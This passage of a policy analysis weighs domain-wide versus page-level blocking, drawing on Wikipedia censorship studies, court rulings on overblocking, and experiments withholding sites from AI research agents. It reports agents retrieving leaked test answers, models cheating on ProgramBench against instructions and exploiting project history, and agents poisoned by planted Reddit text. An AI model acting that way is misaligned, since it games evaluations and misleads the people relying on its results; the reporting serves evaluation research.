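The Wikimedia Foundation gave the researchers server data on requests for 1.7 million articles from November 2011 to April 2016, and on total requests for each language edition from May 2015 to June 2016 (Silicon UK's *Wikipedia Encryption ‘Has Decreased Censorship’ Thanks To HTTPS*). An algorithm searched these records for unusual changes in traffic from individual countries. Mainly in June 2016, the researchers also had servers in different countries try to load all 292 language editions and recorded what failed. There were 41 of these servers, according to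 Harvard Magazine's *Wikipedia’s Fight Against Censorship*. The report covers 15 countries in detail, including China, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, all of which had censored Wikipedia at some time.

In June 2016 only three countries appeared to be interfering with any edition of Wikipedia. China was blocking the Chinese edition. Uzbekistan seemed to interfere intermittently with the Uzbek edition, and Thailand with the Yiddish one, though Justin Clark thought the Thai interference was probably a misconfiguration. Iran had blocked 963 Persian articles three years earlier but had left the encrypted site open. Most governments that had to choose between allowing all of Wikipedia and blocking all of it had allowed it.

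The finding fits the Russian episode, but a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about the cause. Every language edition changed to HTTPS at about the same time, which left no unencrypted editions for comparison. Governments may also have relaxed or tightened censorship that year for other reasons. The result also depends on the study's end date. Turkey blocked every edition ten months after June 2016, so a study that ended in 2017 would have had less encouraging results.

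The number of countries censoring Wikipedia fell, but China's move from blocking some articles to blocking the whole Chinese edition may have cut off more articles than Iran's readers gained. Some of Iran's gain also predated the change, since readers there could often use the encrypted version before June 2015. Clark and colleagues do not claim to have calculated the net effect.

A sudden drop in views can come from a block, a natural disaster, political unrest or a network fault, and the researchers left many suspicious events unexplained. An algorithm that looks for changes in traffic will presumably also miss an article that a government blocked before the records began and never unblocked.

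A later report from the same centre, *The Shifting Landscape of Global Internet Censorship*, is less optimistic about the web as a whole. In this 45-country survey, described earlier, Zittrain, Faris and colleagues (2017) concluded that encryption and the shift to large platforms had in some cases led to broader crackdowns. Both reports' conclusions can be true, because Wikipedia is popular and useful enough that blocking it has serious drawbacks, while less valuable sites are at greater risk of being listed in full.

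### What Chinese readers lost on 19 May 2015

On 19 May 2015, China went from blocking selected articles on Chinese Wikipedia to blocking the whole edition. This change gives the best estimate of how much harmless reading a broad block removes. Censors had already blocked the articles they objected to, so nearly everything readers lost that day was material the censors had been willing to leave open. The full block came a few weeks before Wikipedia finished moving to HTTPS, apparently in anticipation of the move.

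The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used Wikimedia's hourly page counts, which showed that the block began between 3 and 4 p.m. Chinese time. The Chinese edition had 664,694 views in the hour from 2 p.m. and 421,663 in the hour from 4 p.m. They used the difference of 243,031 views, more than a third, as their estimate of hourly views from mainland China. They estimated the loss at about 3 million views a day.

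The page counts don't include readers' locations, so Pan and Roberts relied on the block's suddenness. The day's news had not caused it, so people were presumably reading as usual until it started. The study covered 372,208 pages, leaving out those that hardly anyone opened.

Many of the pages that lost the most views were obscure. The article on Susan B. Anthony, the American campaigner for women's suffrage, lost 139 views between the two hours, and the one on ghost marriage lost 196. Readers had been reaching these pages through Wikipedia's homepage, which features different articles every day. Of the 100 pages that lost the most views, 65 were linked from that day's homepage, directly or through one or two other articles.

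Pan and Roberts then separated views prompted by the homepage from views by people who had sought out a page. Their example is the article on the American one-dollar coin, which was on the homepage that day. It had about 150 views in the hour before the block, against about 10 the day before, so about 140 came through the homepage. After the block it had about 25 views, against about 5 at the same time the next day, so about 20 were still coming through the homepage from outside mainland China. The other 120 homepage views were therefore from the mainland. The block cut total views by about 125, so only about 5 of the lost views came from people in mainland China who were looking for the article. Across all pages, the homepage had prompted about 42 percent of the lost views.

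### Which subjects lost most

Pan and Roberts used a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, to find out what the lost articles were about. The model produced 78 topics from the opening paragraphs of 158,611 pages. People had mostly sought out entertainment and science for themselves, and had reached pages on politics, history and foreign countries through the homepage.

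| Group of topics | Mainland views lost per hour | Share of all 78 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Film, television, music, games, comics, novels and sport (16 topics) | 40,991 | 20.0% |
| The Communist Party, democracy, China's government, Taiwan's politics (4) | 12,103 | 5.9% |
| Biology, chemistry, diseases, mathematics, physics (5) | 11,668 | 5.7% |
| Software, computer systems, information technology (3) | 7,142 | 3.5% |
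| All topics | 204,785 | 100% |

China's censors were concerned about politics, but the four most openly political topics accounted for only about 6 percent of the lost reading, and five scientific topics accounted for nearly as much. The comparison understates interest in forbidden politics, because readers could not open the most sensitive articles even before the block. Even so, the table strongly suggests that the block prevented a lot of reading for little gain.

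The estimates are rough because Pan and Roberts compared two different hours of one afternoon and assumed that people read similar things in both. They also counted chance drops in a page's readership as losses but chance rises as zero, which inflates the totals and probably makes the topics look more alike than they were. Automated programs are unlikely to have affected the estimates much, since they made 1.7 percent of the Chinese edition's views two months later.

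Pan and Roberts also conclude from the homepage effect that the block had different effects on two kinds of reader. Those who wanted a particular fact could look for it on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, but those who would have come across an article by chance could not replace it, because they had nothing to search for.

### Lost reading, mirrors and public pressure in an agent's case

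The main result probably carries over to a scientific agent. If a developer lists all of Wikipedia because of a few hazardous passages, most of what the agent loses will be unrelated to those passages. The size of the loss will differ. An agent doesn't open the homepage to see what is new, so the relevant part of the Chinese figures is the 58 percent that readers had sought out, which contained proportionally more science. But agents also find pages they had no specific reason to expect by following links and reading search results. If a domain-level entry removes those pages, agents, like people, can't search for what they don't know about.

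Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its text, and many sites do. Because the copies include both harmless and hazardous passages, listing Wikipedia's whole domain does less damage than one would expect from the page counts, but also gives less protection. The two effects roughly cancel in the break-even formula. Listing the copies too would restore the protection, but the agent would lose the harmless text completely.

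Other losses from blocking Wikipedia have no counterpart when an AI agent is blocked. The economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that when China blocked the Chinese edition in 2005, contributors outside the block wrote 42.8 percent less on average, because they had lost much of their audience. Blocking an agent that only reads does not shrink contributors' audience, unless so many people replace Wikipedia with agents that its editors notice.

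An agent's fetch tool receives the full address, so the agent's developer doesn't have to choose between listing all of Wikipedia and listing none of it. The developer can list individual articles, as China did until 2015 and Iran did in 2013.

The public pressure that ended several of these blocks does not carry over to hazard lists either. The blocks in Russia, Iran and Pakistan ended in days, and OONI suggests that governments often leave a popular site open because they expect a backlash. Users who never learn that a hazard list has removed Wikipedia won't complain, so a mistaken entry could last as long as Turkey's block did. The developer can partly make up for the missing complaints by recording every request the list refuses and having someone read a sample to estimate how much of the refused material was harmless.

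## Court judgments on blocking a platform for a few pages

Five court judgments deal with people who lost access to a site because of somebody else's page. One is from the United States, one from Turkey's Constitutional Court, and three from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against countries that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. The government lost all five. The judgments bind states, so they don't govern a company's list for its own agent, but anyone who proposes listing a whole host can ask the same questions the judges asked.

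### The proportionality test

To decide whether a limit on free expression is proportionate, European courts usually ask whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether something less restrictive would have worked, and whether the gain justifies the loss. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to give and receive information, the state's law must also have allowed the measure clearly enough for people to foresee it. American courts apply a similar test, called intermediate scrutiny, to many laws that limit speech as a side effect. The government must prove that the law directly reduces a real harm and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

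The break-even formula compares the gain and loss from blocking a whole site, given an estimate of what a URL list can cover. Proportionality also requires looking for a narrower measure first.

### Pennsylvania's notices to internet providers

In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), the federal district court in eastern Pennsylvania ruled on a 2002 state law against child sexual abuse images. A provider that did not cut off access to an address within five days of a court order faced fines of up to $30,000 and up to seven years in prison. The attorney general's office sought only one such order. Otherwise it sent providers about 470 informal notices, covering roughly 376 different addresses.

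Filtering by full URL would have left every other site reachable, but no provider could do it across its whole network. Most blocked the site's IP address instead, and some blocked its domain name. Judge DuBois found that these blocks had cut off more than 1,190,000 innocent websites, about 3,000 for every web address in the notices.

That total is a rough estimate, and it counts sites rather than attempted visits. Based on the figures in the judge's findings, three IP addresses, each serving hundreds of thousands of independent sites, accounted for about 98 percent of it. The overblocking was therefore concentrated in a few large hosts, as in the *FilteredWeb* study of China.

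In July 2003 Laura Blain, who ran the website of a rural community centre, found that she couldn't open it through her provider, Epix. She and her hosting company searched for a technical fault for days before she called Epix, which had blocked the site's IP address because of one notice. At least 15,574 other sites shared that address. She also ran a school's website there, and had to pay another company to host it.

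### How the judge answered the state

Pennsylvania argued that the providers, not the law, had caused the overblocking by choosing the filtering method. Judge DuBois rejected this because the providers had chosen reasonably among the available methods. He relied on a Supreme Court case about a cable television law. Most operators had responded to that law by moving adult channels to late-night hours because their scrambling equipment leaked, and the Court judged the law by what operators could reasonably be expected to do.

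The state also recommended URL filtering. The judge replied that he had to assess the law based on the technology that existed. Verizon had estimated that URL filtering would cost well over a million dollars on its network.

Another suggestion was that providers ask the host to remove the images. The attorney general's office had done this in more than 70 cases and got the images removed every time. But the judge didn't accept it as a real alternative for providers, because a provider might not reach the host within five days and risked prosecution if the host put the images back.

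As for the law's benefits, the state had no evidence that it had reduced child abuse. Users could get around the blocks with a proxy, and a site's operator could move to a new IP address. Judge DuBois didn't have to decide whether the stricter American test applied, because the law failed the more lenient one.

He also objected to the procedure. A judge could issue an order without hearing the site's owner, and the informal notices involved no judge. After 30 days, staff checked that each block still worked, but not whether the images were still there. At least 45 of the targeted sites had disappeared by the trial. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the advocacy group that brought the case, registered an expired domain that AOL was still blocking and used it to publish an account of the lawsuit.

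### Google Sites in Turkey

In June 2009 a court in Denizli ordered one website on Google Sites, a free service for building websites, blocked because prosecutors accused its owner of insulting the memory of Atatürk, Turkey's founder. The next day the telecommunications directorate told the court that it could block the site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım lost access to his site, where he published academic work. He asked the court to block only the offending URL, but the court refused and cited the directorate again. The prosecution ended in March 2011 because nobody could identify the owner, yet Yıldırım still couldn't open his site in April 2012.

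In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10. The Turkish government filed no defence on the merits, so the directorate's claim was the only justification the Court could examine. The Court criticised the Turkish judges for accepting the claim without checking whether a narrower measure was possible or considering how much harmless material the block made unavailable. Nothing in the file showed that anyone had told Google about the illegal site. Turkish law required hosts to remove illegal content once they knew of it, if they technically could, so a message to Google might have been enough.

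The Court held that the Turkish law was too unclear and had too few safeguards. This settled the case, so the Court did not decide whether the block was necessary or proportionate. It also accepted that a state may sometimes, under tight legal control, restrict a publication before a court has ruled on it.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque agreed with the result but wanted firmer rules. He wrote in a separate opinion that indiscriminate blocks that affect lawful sites as well as an illegal one are never justified. He proposed eleven requirements for a blocking law, including a time limit, a reasoned order, notice to the people affected and a right of appeal. The other judges did not adopt his list, but it is the most detailed one in these cases.

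### YouTube's users in Turkey

A Turkish court also blocked all of YouTube because of ten pages that it considered insulting to Atatürk. Three academics who used YouTube appealed, but the Turkish courts dismissed the appeal because the academics were not parties to the criminal investigation (*Cengiz and Others v. Turkey*, 2015). The block lasted from May 2008 to October 2010, according to CGLJ's *Turkish YouTube Ban Breached Freedom of Expression, European Court Holds* (2016).

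The European Court first had to decide whether people who only used a site could complain about a block. It decided that these three could, because they were active users and YouTube gave them access to political and social information that was hard to find elsewhere. A year earlier it had rejected a complaint by one of them, Yaman Akdeniz, about two blocked music sites, partly because he could listen to music in other ways. In effect, the Court considered whether users had substitutes, which also matters in the break-even formula.

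The Court then found that the block had no legal basis. According to case notes from the Council of Europe, to which the Court belongs, Turkish law allowed a block of particular content but not of a whole site because of one page. ARTICLE 19's *Civil society tells Strasbourg court blanket ban on Wikipedia is disproportionate* reports that a Turkish agency could still block whole websites in a wide range of circumstances in 2019.

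### Sites that shared an address in Russia

In December 2012 Vladimir Kharitonov's site about electronic publishing became unavailable in Russia. The authorities were targeting a collection of cannabis-themed stories called *The Rastaman Tales*, which had the same IP address, according to Access Now, a digital rights organisation. The block ended on 22 March 2013. Kharitonov accepted that the authorities could lawfully fight drug information but argued that the effect on his site was disproportionate. He lost in two Russian courts, and the Constitutional Court declined to hear his case, according to *ECtHR finds Russian website blocking approach contrary to Article 10 ECHR* (2020).

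The European Court ruled for Kharitonov in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* in June 2020. It called blocking an entire website an extreme measure, comparable to banning a newspaper or a television station. Russian law gave the regulator, Roskomnadzor, wide discretion and did not require anyone to assess the effect on other sites before a block. The Court also found that Kharitonov had had no effective remedy in Russia.

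The European Court of Human Rights decided Kharitonov's case and three similar Russian cases on the same day. Voorhoof (2020), in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia, OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*, distinguishes collateral blocking, which affected Kharitonov, from excessive blocking, in which the authorities block a whole site because of one page or file. Putting a mixed-content host's entire domain on a hazard list is closer to excessive blocking. In *Bulgakov v. Russia*, an excessive blocking case, the site's owner deleted the banned e-book that had caused the block, but the Russian courts refused to unblock the site because the original order covered all of it.

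### The Turkish Constitutional Court on Wikipedia

Turkey's long block of Wikipedia, which began in 2017, led to the only one of the five judgments in which a national constitutional court ruled against its own government. According to Esin Attorney Partnership's *Constitutional Court's Long-Awaited Wikipedia Decision Published* (2020), the authorities had objected to two English articles, "State Sponsored Terrorism" and "Foreign Involvement in Syrian Civil War", and treated them as an urgent threat to life and national security. The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release concerning the Judgment Finding a Violation* (2020) reports that they justified blocking the whole site by claiming that blocking single URLs was technically impossible. That was true for internet providers after Wikipedia moved to HTTPS.

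The court nevertheless found a violation in December 2019, by ten votes to six. IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, reports that the court considered a block of unlimited length disproportionate and noted that Wikipedia's editors had since changed the articles. The ruling came more than two and a half years after the Wikimedia Foundation applied to the court. Verfassungsblog's *Why the Turkish Constitutional Court's Wikipedia Decision is No Reason to Celebrate* criticises the delay and the dissenting judges, who argued that Turkey had been especially vulnerable to such content in 2017. Even if they were right about 2017, they did not explain why the block was still necessary in 2019.

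### What the authorities did in each case

| Case | Search for a narrower measure | Harm to others | Notice to those affected | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Staff asked some hosts to remove images | Not weighed | None | No hearing for site owners |
| Google Sites | Court accepted that none existed | Not weighed | None on file | Yıldırım lost |
| YouTube | Law allowed one, but the court blocked the whole site | Not weighed | None to users | Refused to users |
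| Russia | Law did not require one | Not weighed | None required | Kharitonov lost |
| Wikipedia | Authorities called it impossible | Weighed only by the Constitutional Court | Wikimedia knew of the complaint | Won after more than two years |

### Questions for a proposed whole-host entry

A developer could turn these failures into questions and require written answers before a domain-level entry takes effect.

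| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which pages are the reason for the entry, and what harm could they do? | Pinto de Albuquerque's list |
| What evidence is there that the entry would reduce that harm? | Pennsylvania |
| Who checked that a URL-level entry or a page screen would not be enough? | Google Sites |
| How many harmless requests in the agent's logs would the entry have refused? | Russia |
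| Has anyone reported the pages to the host? | Pennsylvania, Google Sites |
| When does the entry expire, and who will look at the pages again? | Wikipedia, Pennsylvania |
| Will the agent tell the user that it could not read the host? | Pennsylvania |
| Can any user ask for a review, including one whose work has nothing to do with the hazard? | YouTube |
| Can a researcher with a good reason get an exception? | Council of Europe guidance on filters |

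Pinto de Albuquerque quotes a 2008 recommendation advising states not to block even illegal content for people who can show a legitimate need for it, particularly for research. A vaccine laboratory would be an obvious example.

If a developer wanted to list all of Codeyard because of the three pages in `toxin-notes`, the entry would probably fail on the third question. A fetch tool can easily block single pages, which Pennsylvania's providers could not do in 2004. If the developer has bought a fetch tool that accepts only domains, that tool may indeed allow nothing narrower. But the developer can still replace it or add a page screen, so the claim that nothing narrower is possible deserves more checking than the Denizli court gave it.

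Listing a whole host is easier to justify when the danger is new and severe. None of the judges had to weigh a harm on the scale of a pandemic, and among the European judges, only Pinto de Albuquerque ruled out wide blocks in principle. If someone posts a dangerous method on Codeyard and people begin copying it, a developer could list the whole host for a few days while staff find the copies. An expiry date would keep the entry from lasting for years, as Turkey's block of Wikipedia did.

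Some of the legal safeguards need adjusting for hazard lists. A court order identifies the page it targets, but a developer should tell users only which host the agent could not read, because exact addresses would help malicious users. Site owners also have a weaker claim than Yıldırım or Kharitonov had, because the public can still open their sites in a browser. Most of the material on a hazard list would be legal, and no court will have ruled on it beforehand. The developer's reviewers therefore have to decide whether a page is hazardous, and they may be wrong.

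The judgments would matter more directly if a government required developers to keep a hazard list. Pennsylvania was held responsible even though private companies had chosen how to comply. The same argument could be made against a government whose penalties pushed developers into listing whole hosts.

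## Experiments that remove whole sites from research agents

A researcher can directly measure what an AI agent loses when a site is blocked by running the agent on the same questions with and without access to that site. Two published studies did this. A third counted how often address patterns, like those on a hazard list, match an agent's search results. The unwanted material in these studies was leaked test answers or planted advertising, not dangerous science, but most of it was on mixed-content hosts, so the choice of what to list was much the same as for a hazard list.

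### Leaked test answers on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a site where AI researchers share datasets and models, and anyone with an account can upload. Some users have uploaded copies of the question sets that developers use to test AI systems, with the answers. An agent that searches the web during a test can find a copy and look up the answer.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often research agents retrieve test material from the web while being tested. They ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions written by experts), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as affected if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face URL containing the test's name.

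On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved such an address for 80 to 86 questions each, or about 3.4 percent. The share was about 1 percent for SimpleQA and 2 to 4 percent for GPQA. These figures are rough. For Humanity's Last Exam, the check looked for the letters "hle" anywhere in a Hugging Face address, so it would have counted a dataset with "athletes" in its address and missed a copy of the exam under another name.

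The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face require users to request access, but people with access had uploaded open copies. The official files also contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AI developers recognise the test and keep it out of their training data. Some uploaders had removed this string, so a hazard list that relied on such markers would miss their copies.

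### Accuracy after blocking the whole domain

Han and colleagues then used Perplexity's search filter to exclude all of `huggingface.co` and reran the affected questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percent. If that is a drop in percentage points, each agent lost roughly a dozen correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam, and its score on the full test would have fallen by about half a percentage point (15 percent of 3.4 percent).

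Han and colleagues found only a modest overall drop on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Turning off search altogether lowered scores far more. Sonar Deep Research, the most thorough of the three agents, scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it. GPQA scores hardly changed under any condition, even without search, presumably because the models could already answer most of the questions. A test like that can't measure what an agent loses when a site is removed.

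The drop in accuracy doesn't measure overblocking, because some of it may come from agents no longer copying answers from a leaked dataset, which is what the block was meant to prevent. The block does harm when it removes a legitimate source on Hugging Face that an agent would have used to work out the answer, such as a model's documentation. On the affected questions, copying probably explains most of the drop, since agents in the logs abandoned their own calculations in favour of the leaked answer. On the other 97 percent of questions, a drop would come from lost legitimate sources, leaked answers that the crude address check missed, or chance.

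Han and colleagues did not include a run that blocked only the leaked copies. Comparing it with the run without Hugging Face would have separated the two effects and shown how much blocking the whole domain, instead of individual URLs, hurt the agents' performance. They did include a run in which the agents could search only Hugging Face. On the two tests where search mattered, the agents did much worse in that run than when they could search the rest of the web for pages older than the test. So Hugging Face probably held little legitimate help for these questions, but an agent working on machine learning would need it far more.

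Blocking Hugging Face also left leaked answers available on other sites. When the researchers limited the search to pages published before each test came out, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below those of the unrestricted agents. Some of the unrestricted agents' correct answers had therefore come from later pages, which could include copies of the tests, commentary on them, or newer information. The date filter was imperfect because Perplexity lacks publication dates for some pages. Han and colleagues concluded that filtering one set of addresses is not enough and recommended combining several kinds of filter.

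The effect of the block also depends on the agent. The researchers tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Listing the domain would have had almost no effect on these agents' research and provided almost no protection.

### Eight user-content sites and 176 consumer questions

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) showed in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that someone who adds a sentence to a popular Reddit thread can get research agents to recommend an invented product. The simplest defence is to keep agents away from sites where anyone can post, so the researchers tested the drawbacks of doing that.

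In one experiment, researchers used Co-STORM, an open-source agent in which several AI participants discuss a topic, search the web and write a report with citations. They ran it on 176 questions with all sites available, and again without Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora.

| Average per question | All sites | Eight sites blocked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
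| Different addresses retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 | −18% |
| Entries in the agent's notes | 17.1 | 15.2 | −11% |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 | −13% |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 | −6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 | −1% |

The agent had been retrieving 2.1 addresses per question from the eight sites. Without those sites, it retrieved 2.3 fewer addresses per question in total, and it didn't run extra searches to make up the difference. If an agent doesn't look for substitutes, the effective value of *s* in the break-even formula is lower than it could be given what is available on the web.

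The design of the filter may explain part of this. The researchers put the blocklist around Co-STORM's search tool, so it probably removed results after the search engine had chosen them. A search service that excluded the listed sites before choosing its top results could return other pages instead. A developer could also tell the agent when the tool has withheld a result, so that it can search again.

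### A quality score that barely moves

The small drop in quality could mean that the blocked pages contributed little, or that the score can't detect the loss. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. A language model rated each report for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and they think the ratings mainly reflect how well the agent's underlying model writes. A fluent report that omits the best source can still get a high rating if the judge model has no information about that source. They also write that blocking degrades the reports, which is plausible, but their measurements show only a slight decline.

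Removing the eight sites may also have cut off less information for Co-STORM than it would for an agent that reads whole threads. About 70 percent of the addresses Co-STORM retrieved from those sites were on Reddit, which blocks simple automated downloads, so the agent normally received only a search snippet of about 25 words from each thread.

The questions are a poor guide to scientific work. The researchers picked topics where community advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, such as cancelling a cable subscription, finding brunch, choosing a dating app and comparing vacuum cleaners. Wikipedia, the site on the list that matters most for science, was one of five that together supplied only about 8 percent of the user-content addresses. That is at most 29 of the 2,200 addresses in the whole experiment, so the results show almost nothing about what an agent loses without Wikipedia.

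In the questions about weight-loss supplements, hardly any user-content page came up more than once, apparently because pages from health authorities dominated the results. Scientific questions may be similar, in which case an agent could answer them nearly as well without Reddit. By the same reasoning, its answers would probably be much worse without a preprint server.

On the same questions, user-content sites made up 12.1 percent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, against 0.4 percent for OpenAI's agent. Zhang and colleagues tested site blocking only on Co-STORM, and they point out that it removes legitimate expertise along with the planted text. Their more selective alternative, having a language model check every retrieved page, would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61 percent.

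### Address patterns matched against medical questions

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, on six sets of medical and scientific questions and recorded every search result and every page the agent opened. They didn't block anything, but their data show how a list of address patterns performs compared with reading the pages.

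They flagged a question if any search result's address matched a pattern on their list. The list covered all of `github.com`, the dataset section of Hugging Face, exam-preparation sites, the names of the question sets, and the words "question", "quiz" and "test". For pages the agent opened, a language model then judged whether the text showed both the question and its correct answer. When people checked these judgments on two of the question sets, about 95 percent or more of the reported leaks were real. On the set where they also looked for missed leaks, the model had found 83 percent of all leaks.

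| Question set | Questions | Flagged by address | Answer visible on an opened page | Visible answers as a share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 994 | 23 | 2% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 1,556 | 507 | 33% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 401 | 34 | 8% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 162 | 42 | 26% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 72 | 3 | 4% |

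MedXpertQA is a 2025 set of specialist exam questions. The patterns flagged 41 percent of them, but the agent opened a page with the answer for fewer than 1 percent. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, which many revision sites have copied, and the agent opened a page with the answer for about a quarter of its questions. The same kind of list was therefore far more precise for the older, widely copied questions than for the newer ones.

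The gap between the two columns overstates overblocking, however, because the researchers matched addresses against every search result but looked for answers only on pages the agent opened. Some flagged results that the agent skipped may have contained the answer, and the language model missed some answers on the pages it did read. The figures also count questions rather than pages, so a question with one flagged result out of ten counts the same as a question with all ten flagged, although a block would hurt the agent much more in the second case.

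Broad patterns probably caused many of the flags. If "test" matches inside longer words, it also matches addresses about testosterone or intestinal disease, both common topics in medicine. The same list contains one very narrow entry, the exact address of an arXiv paper that reproduces leaked questions. The researchers evidently used narrow entries where they knew the offending page and broad ones where they didn't, and a developer compiling a hazard list would probably do the same.

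Accuracy doesn't show clearly whether the flagged pages helped. On MedXpertQA, the agent answered 45 percent of the flagged questions correctly and 38 percent of the others, but on MedMCQA it got 86 percent of the flagged questions right and 90 percent of the others. Wang and colleagues assume that flagged and unflagged questions are equally hard, which may not be true. The clear gain came when the answer itself was visible, with accuracy above 90 percent on MedMCQA. Wang and colleagues conclude that a suspicious address alone doesn't show that an agent benefited.

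One of Wang and colleagues' smaller tests bears on the opposite policy, limiting an agent to trusted sources. Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to search curated collections such as the medical index PubMed, found no leaked answers for 100 MedQA questions, while Gemini Deep Research found them for 60. But when the questions came from PubMed abstracts, Valyu found the source text for most of them (Wang and colleagues give 78 percent in one place and 65 of 100 in another). A list of permitted sources works only if none of those sources contains the unwanted material. A scientific agent limited to PubMed and the preprint servers could still reach any hazardous paper in those collections.

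### Coding tests that cut off GitHub or the whole internet

Researchers who test coding agents often remove GitHub or the internet altogether, usually because narrower measures have failed. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. The researchers gave four models open internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges decided that the three stronger models had cheated on 20 to 36 percent of the tasks, mostly by looking up the original code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of the tasks, so Yang and colleagues concluded that detection was unreliable and cut off the internet.

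Other teams made the same decision. In an early version of *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, 31 percent of runs retrieved the original change from the public record, although the researchers had disguised which project it came from. For *AuraForge* (2026), which trains coding agents to write secure software, researchers first tried hiding the specific revisions that contained the answer. They blocked internet access and package managers after the agents exploited the rest of the project's history, where many programmers had worked on the same feature over the years.

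These results support broad entries in one respect. When an agent is looking for something and pieces of it exist in many places, a list of exact addresses is likely to miss some. An agent would be looking for hazardous material if a malicious user asked it for a dangerous method, but a vaccine researcher's agent would have no such goal and would come across a hazardous page only occasionally.

None of these teams measured what the agents lost. The *DoGBench* researchers accept that internet access can be valuable for documentation work. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bars web fetching in its coding tests and acknowledges that agents may then miss part of a problem's description, because some descriptions link to other pages. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) made GitHub's host name unreachable so that agents couldn't change anything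 outside the test. The block was a fixed part of the set-up, so the results can't show its effect.

### A literature search that publishers' sites cut short

The closest published test on a scientific task is about access to journals. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find every article that mentions the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. An earlier review by hand had found 102 such articles, so the researchers could count how many each tool missed.

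The American Meteorological Society's website blocked automated requests from the coding agent Claude Code but allowed them from its competitor Codex. Of the society's 11 articles in the collection, Claude Code found none and Codex found eight. The block worked like a hazard-list entry for the whole site, and Claude Code evidently didn't find copies of the articles elsewhere. But the block may not explain the whole difference, because the two agents use different models and search differently, and Google Scholar also cut Claude Code off after 15 results.

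Comparing each agent's results with and without library access gives stronger evidence. Codex found 42 of the 102 articles on the open web and 82 after the first author signed in to his university library. Claude Code went from 15 to 79. Most of the gain came from the publisher Wiley, where Claude Code found 12 of 62 articles without the login and 53 with it. Without the login, Claude Code found a third of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 6 percent of those from before 2000, so a review based on its results would have leaned towards recent work.

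These figures show far more clearly than Co-STORM's quality score how much a scientific agent can lose when it can't read a few large hosts. They don't directly measure the effect of adding one site to a hazard list, because the login opened many sites and a subscription database at the same time. Al Kalbani and colleagues also chose a topic on which each article matters. An agent with a general question about storms could probably have answered it from the articles it had.

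### The missing experiment on scientific tasks

No one appears to have published an experiment that takes GitHub, arXiv, PubMed Central (a free archive of biomedical papers) or the patent databases away from a scientific agent and measures the harm to its work. Such an experiment would need to compare four conditions for each host.

| Condition | What the agent can't read | What it would help to measure |
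|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing | Normal performance |
| Domain-level entry | The whole host | Total loss |
| URL-level list | Listed accounts, repositories or papers | Loss from narrow listing, and what the list misses |
| Page screen | Pages that the screen withholds | Loss from false positives, and what the screen misses |

Han and colleagues couldn't isolate the extra performance lost by listing the whole host, which would be the difference between the domain-level and URL-level conditions.

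The experiment does not need real hazards, and using them would be unwise. The researchers could choose a harmless method as a stand-in, such as the synthesis of a particular fabric dye, and have chemists label every page on the host that describes it. The list and the screen would try to withhold those pages. In separate runs, the researchers would instruct the agent to find the dye method, which would show how much each condition lets through when a user is looking for it. A dye may be easier to recognise than a dangerous pathogen, so the results would somewhat overstate how well the screen works.

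All four conditions should use the same frozen collection of documents, so that changes in search results between runs can't be mistaken for effects of the block. *PACE* (2026), a study of AI systems that prove mathematical theorems, has a suitable design. Its search tool returns only arXiv papers released before a cutoff date, each in a fixed version with a fingerprint of its contents. An experimenter could replace the date rule with a hazard list. The block would have to cover the search tool, the fetch tool and the code sandbox.

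The choice of tasks matters most. Unlike GPQA questions, they should be too hard for the model to answer from memory, but not so hard that the agent nearly always fails. In *ResearchGym*, the main agent beat the existing methods in only one of 15 attempts, so blocking a site could hardly lower its success rate. Literature searches with a known answer, like the one for the Spanish plume, would work better. *TaxoBench* (2026) scores agents on how many of the papers cited by experts they find. The best agent found about 21 percent, which is high enough for a block to cause a measurable drop.

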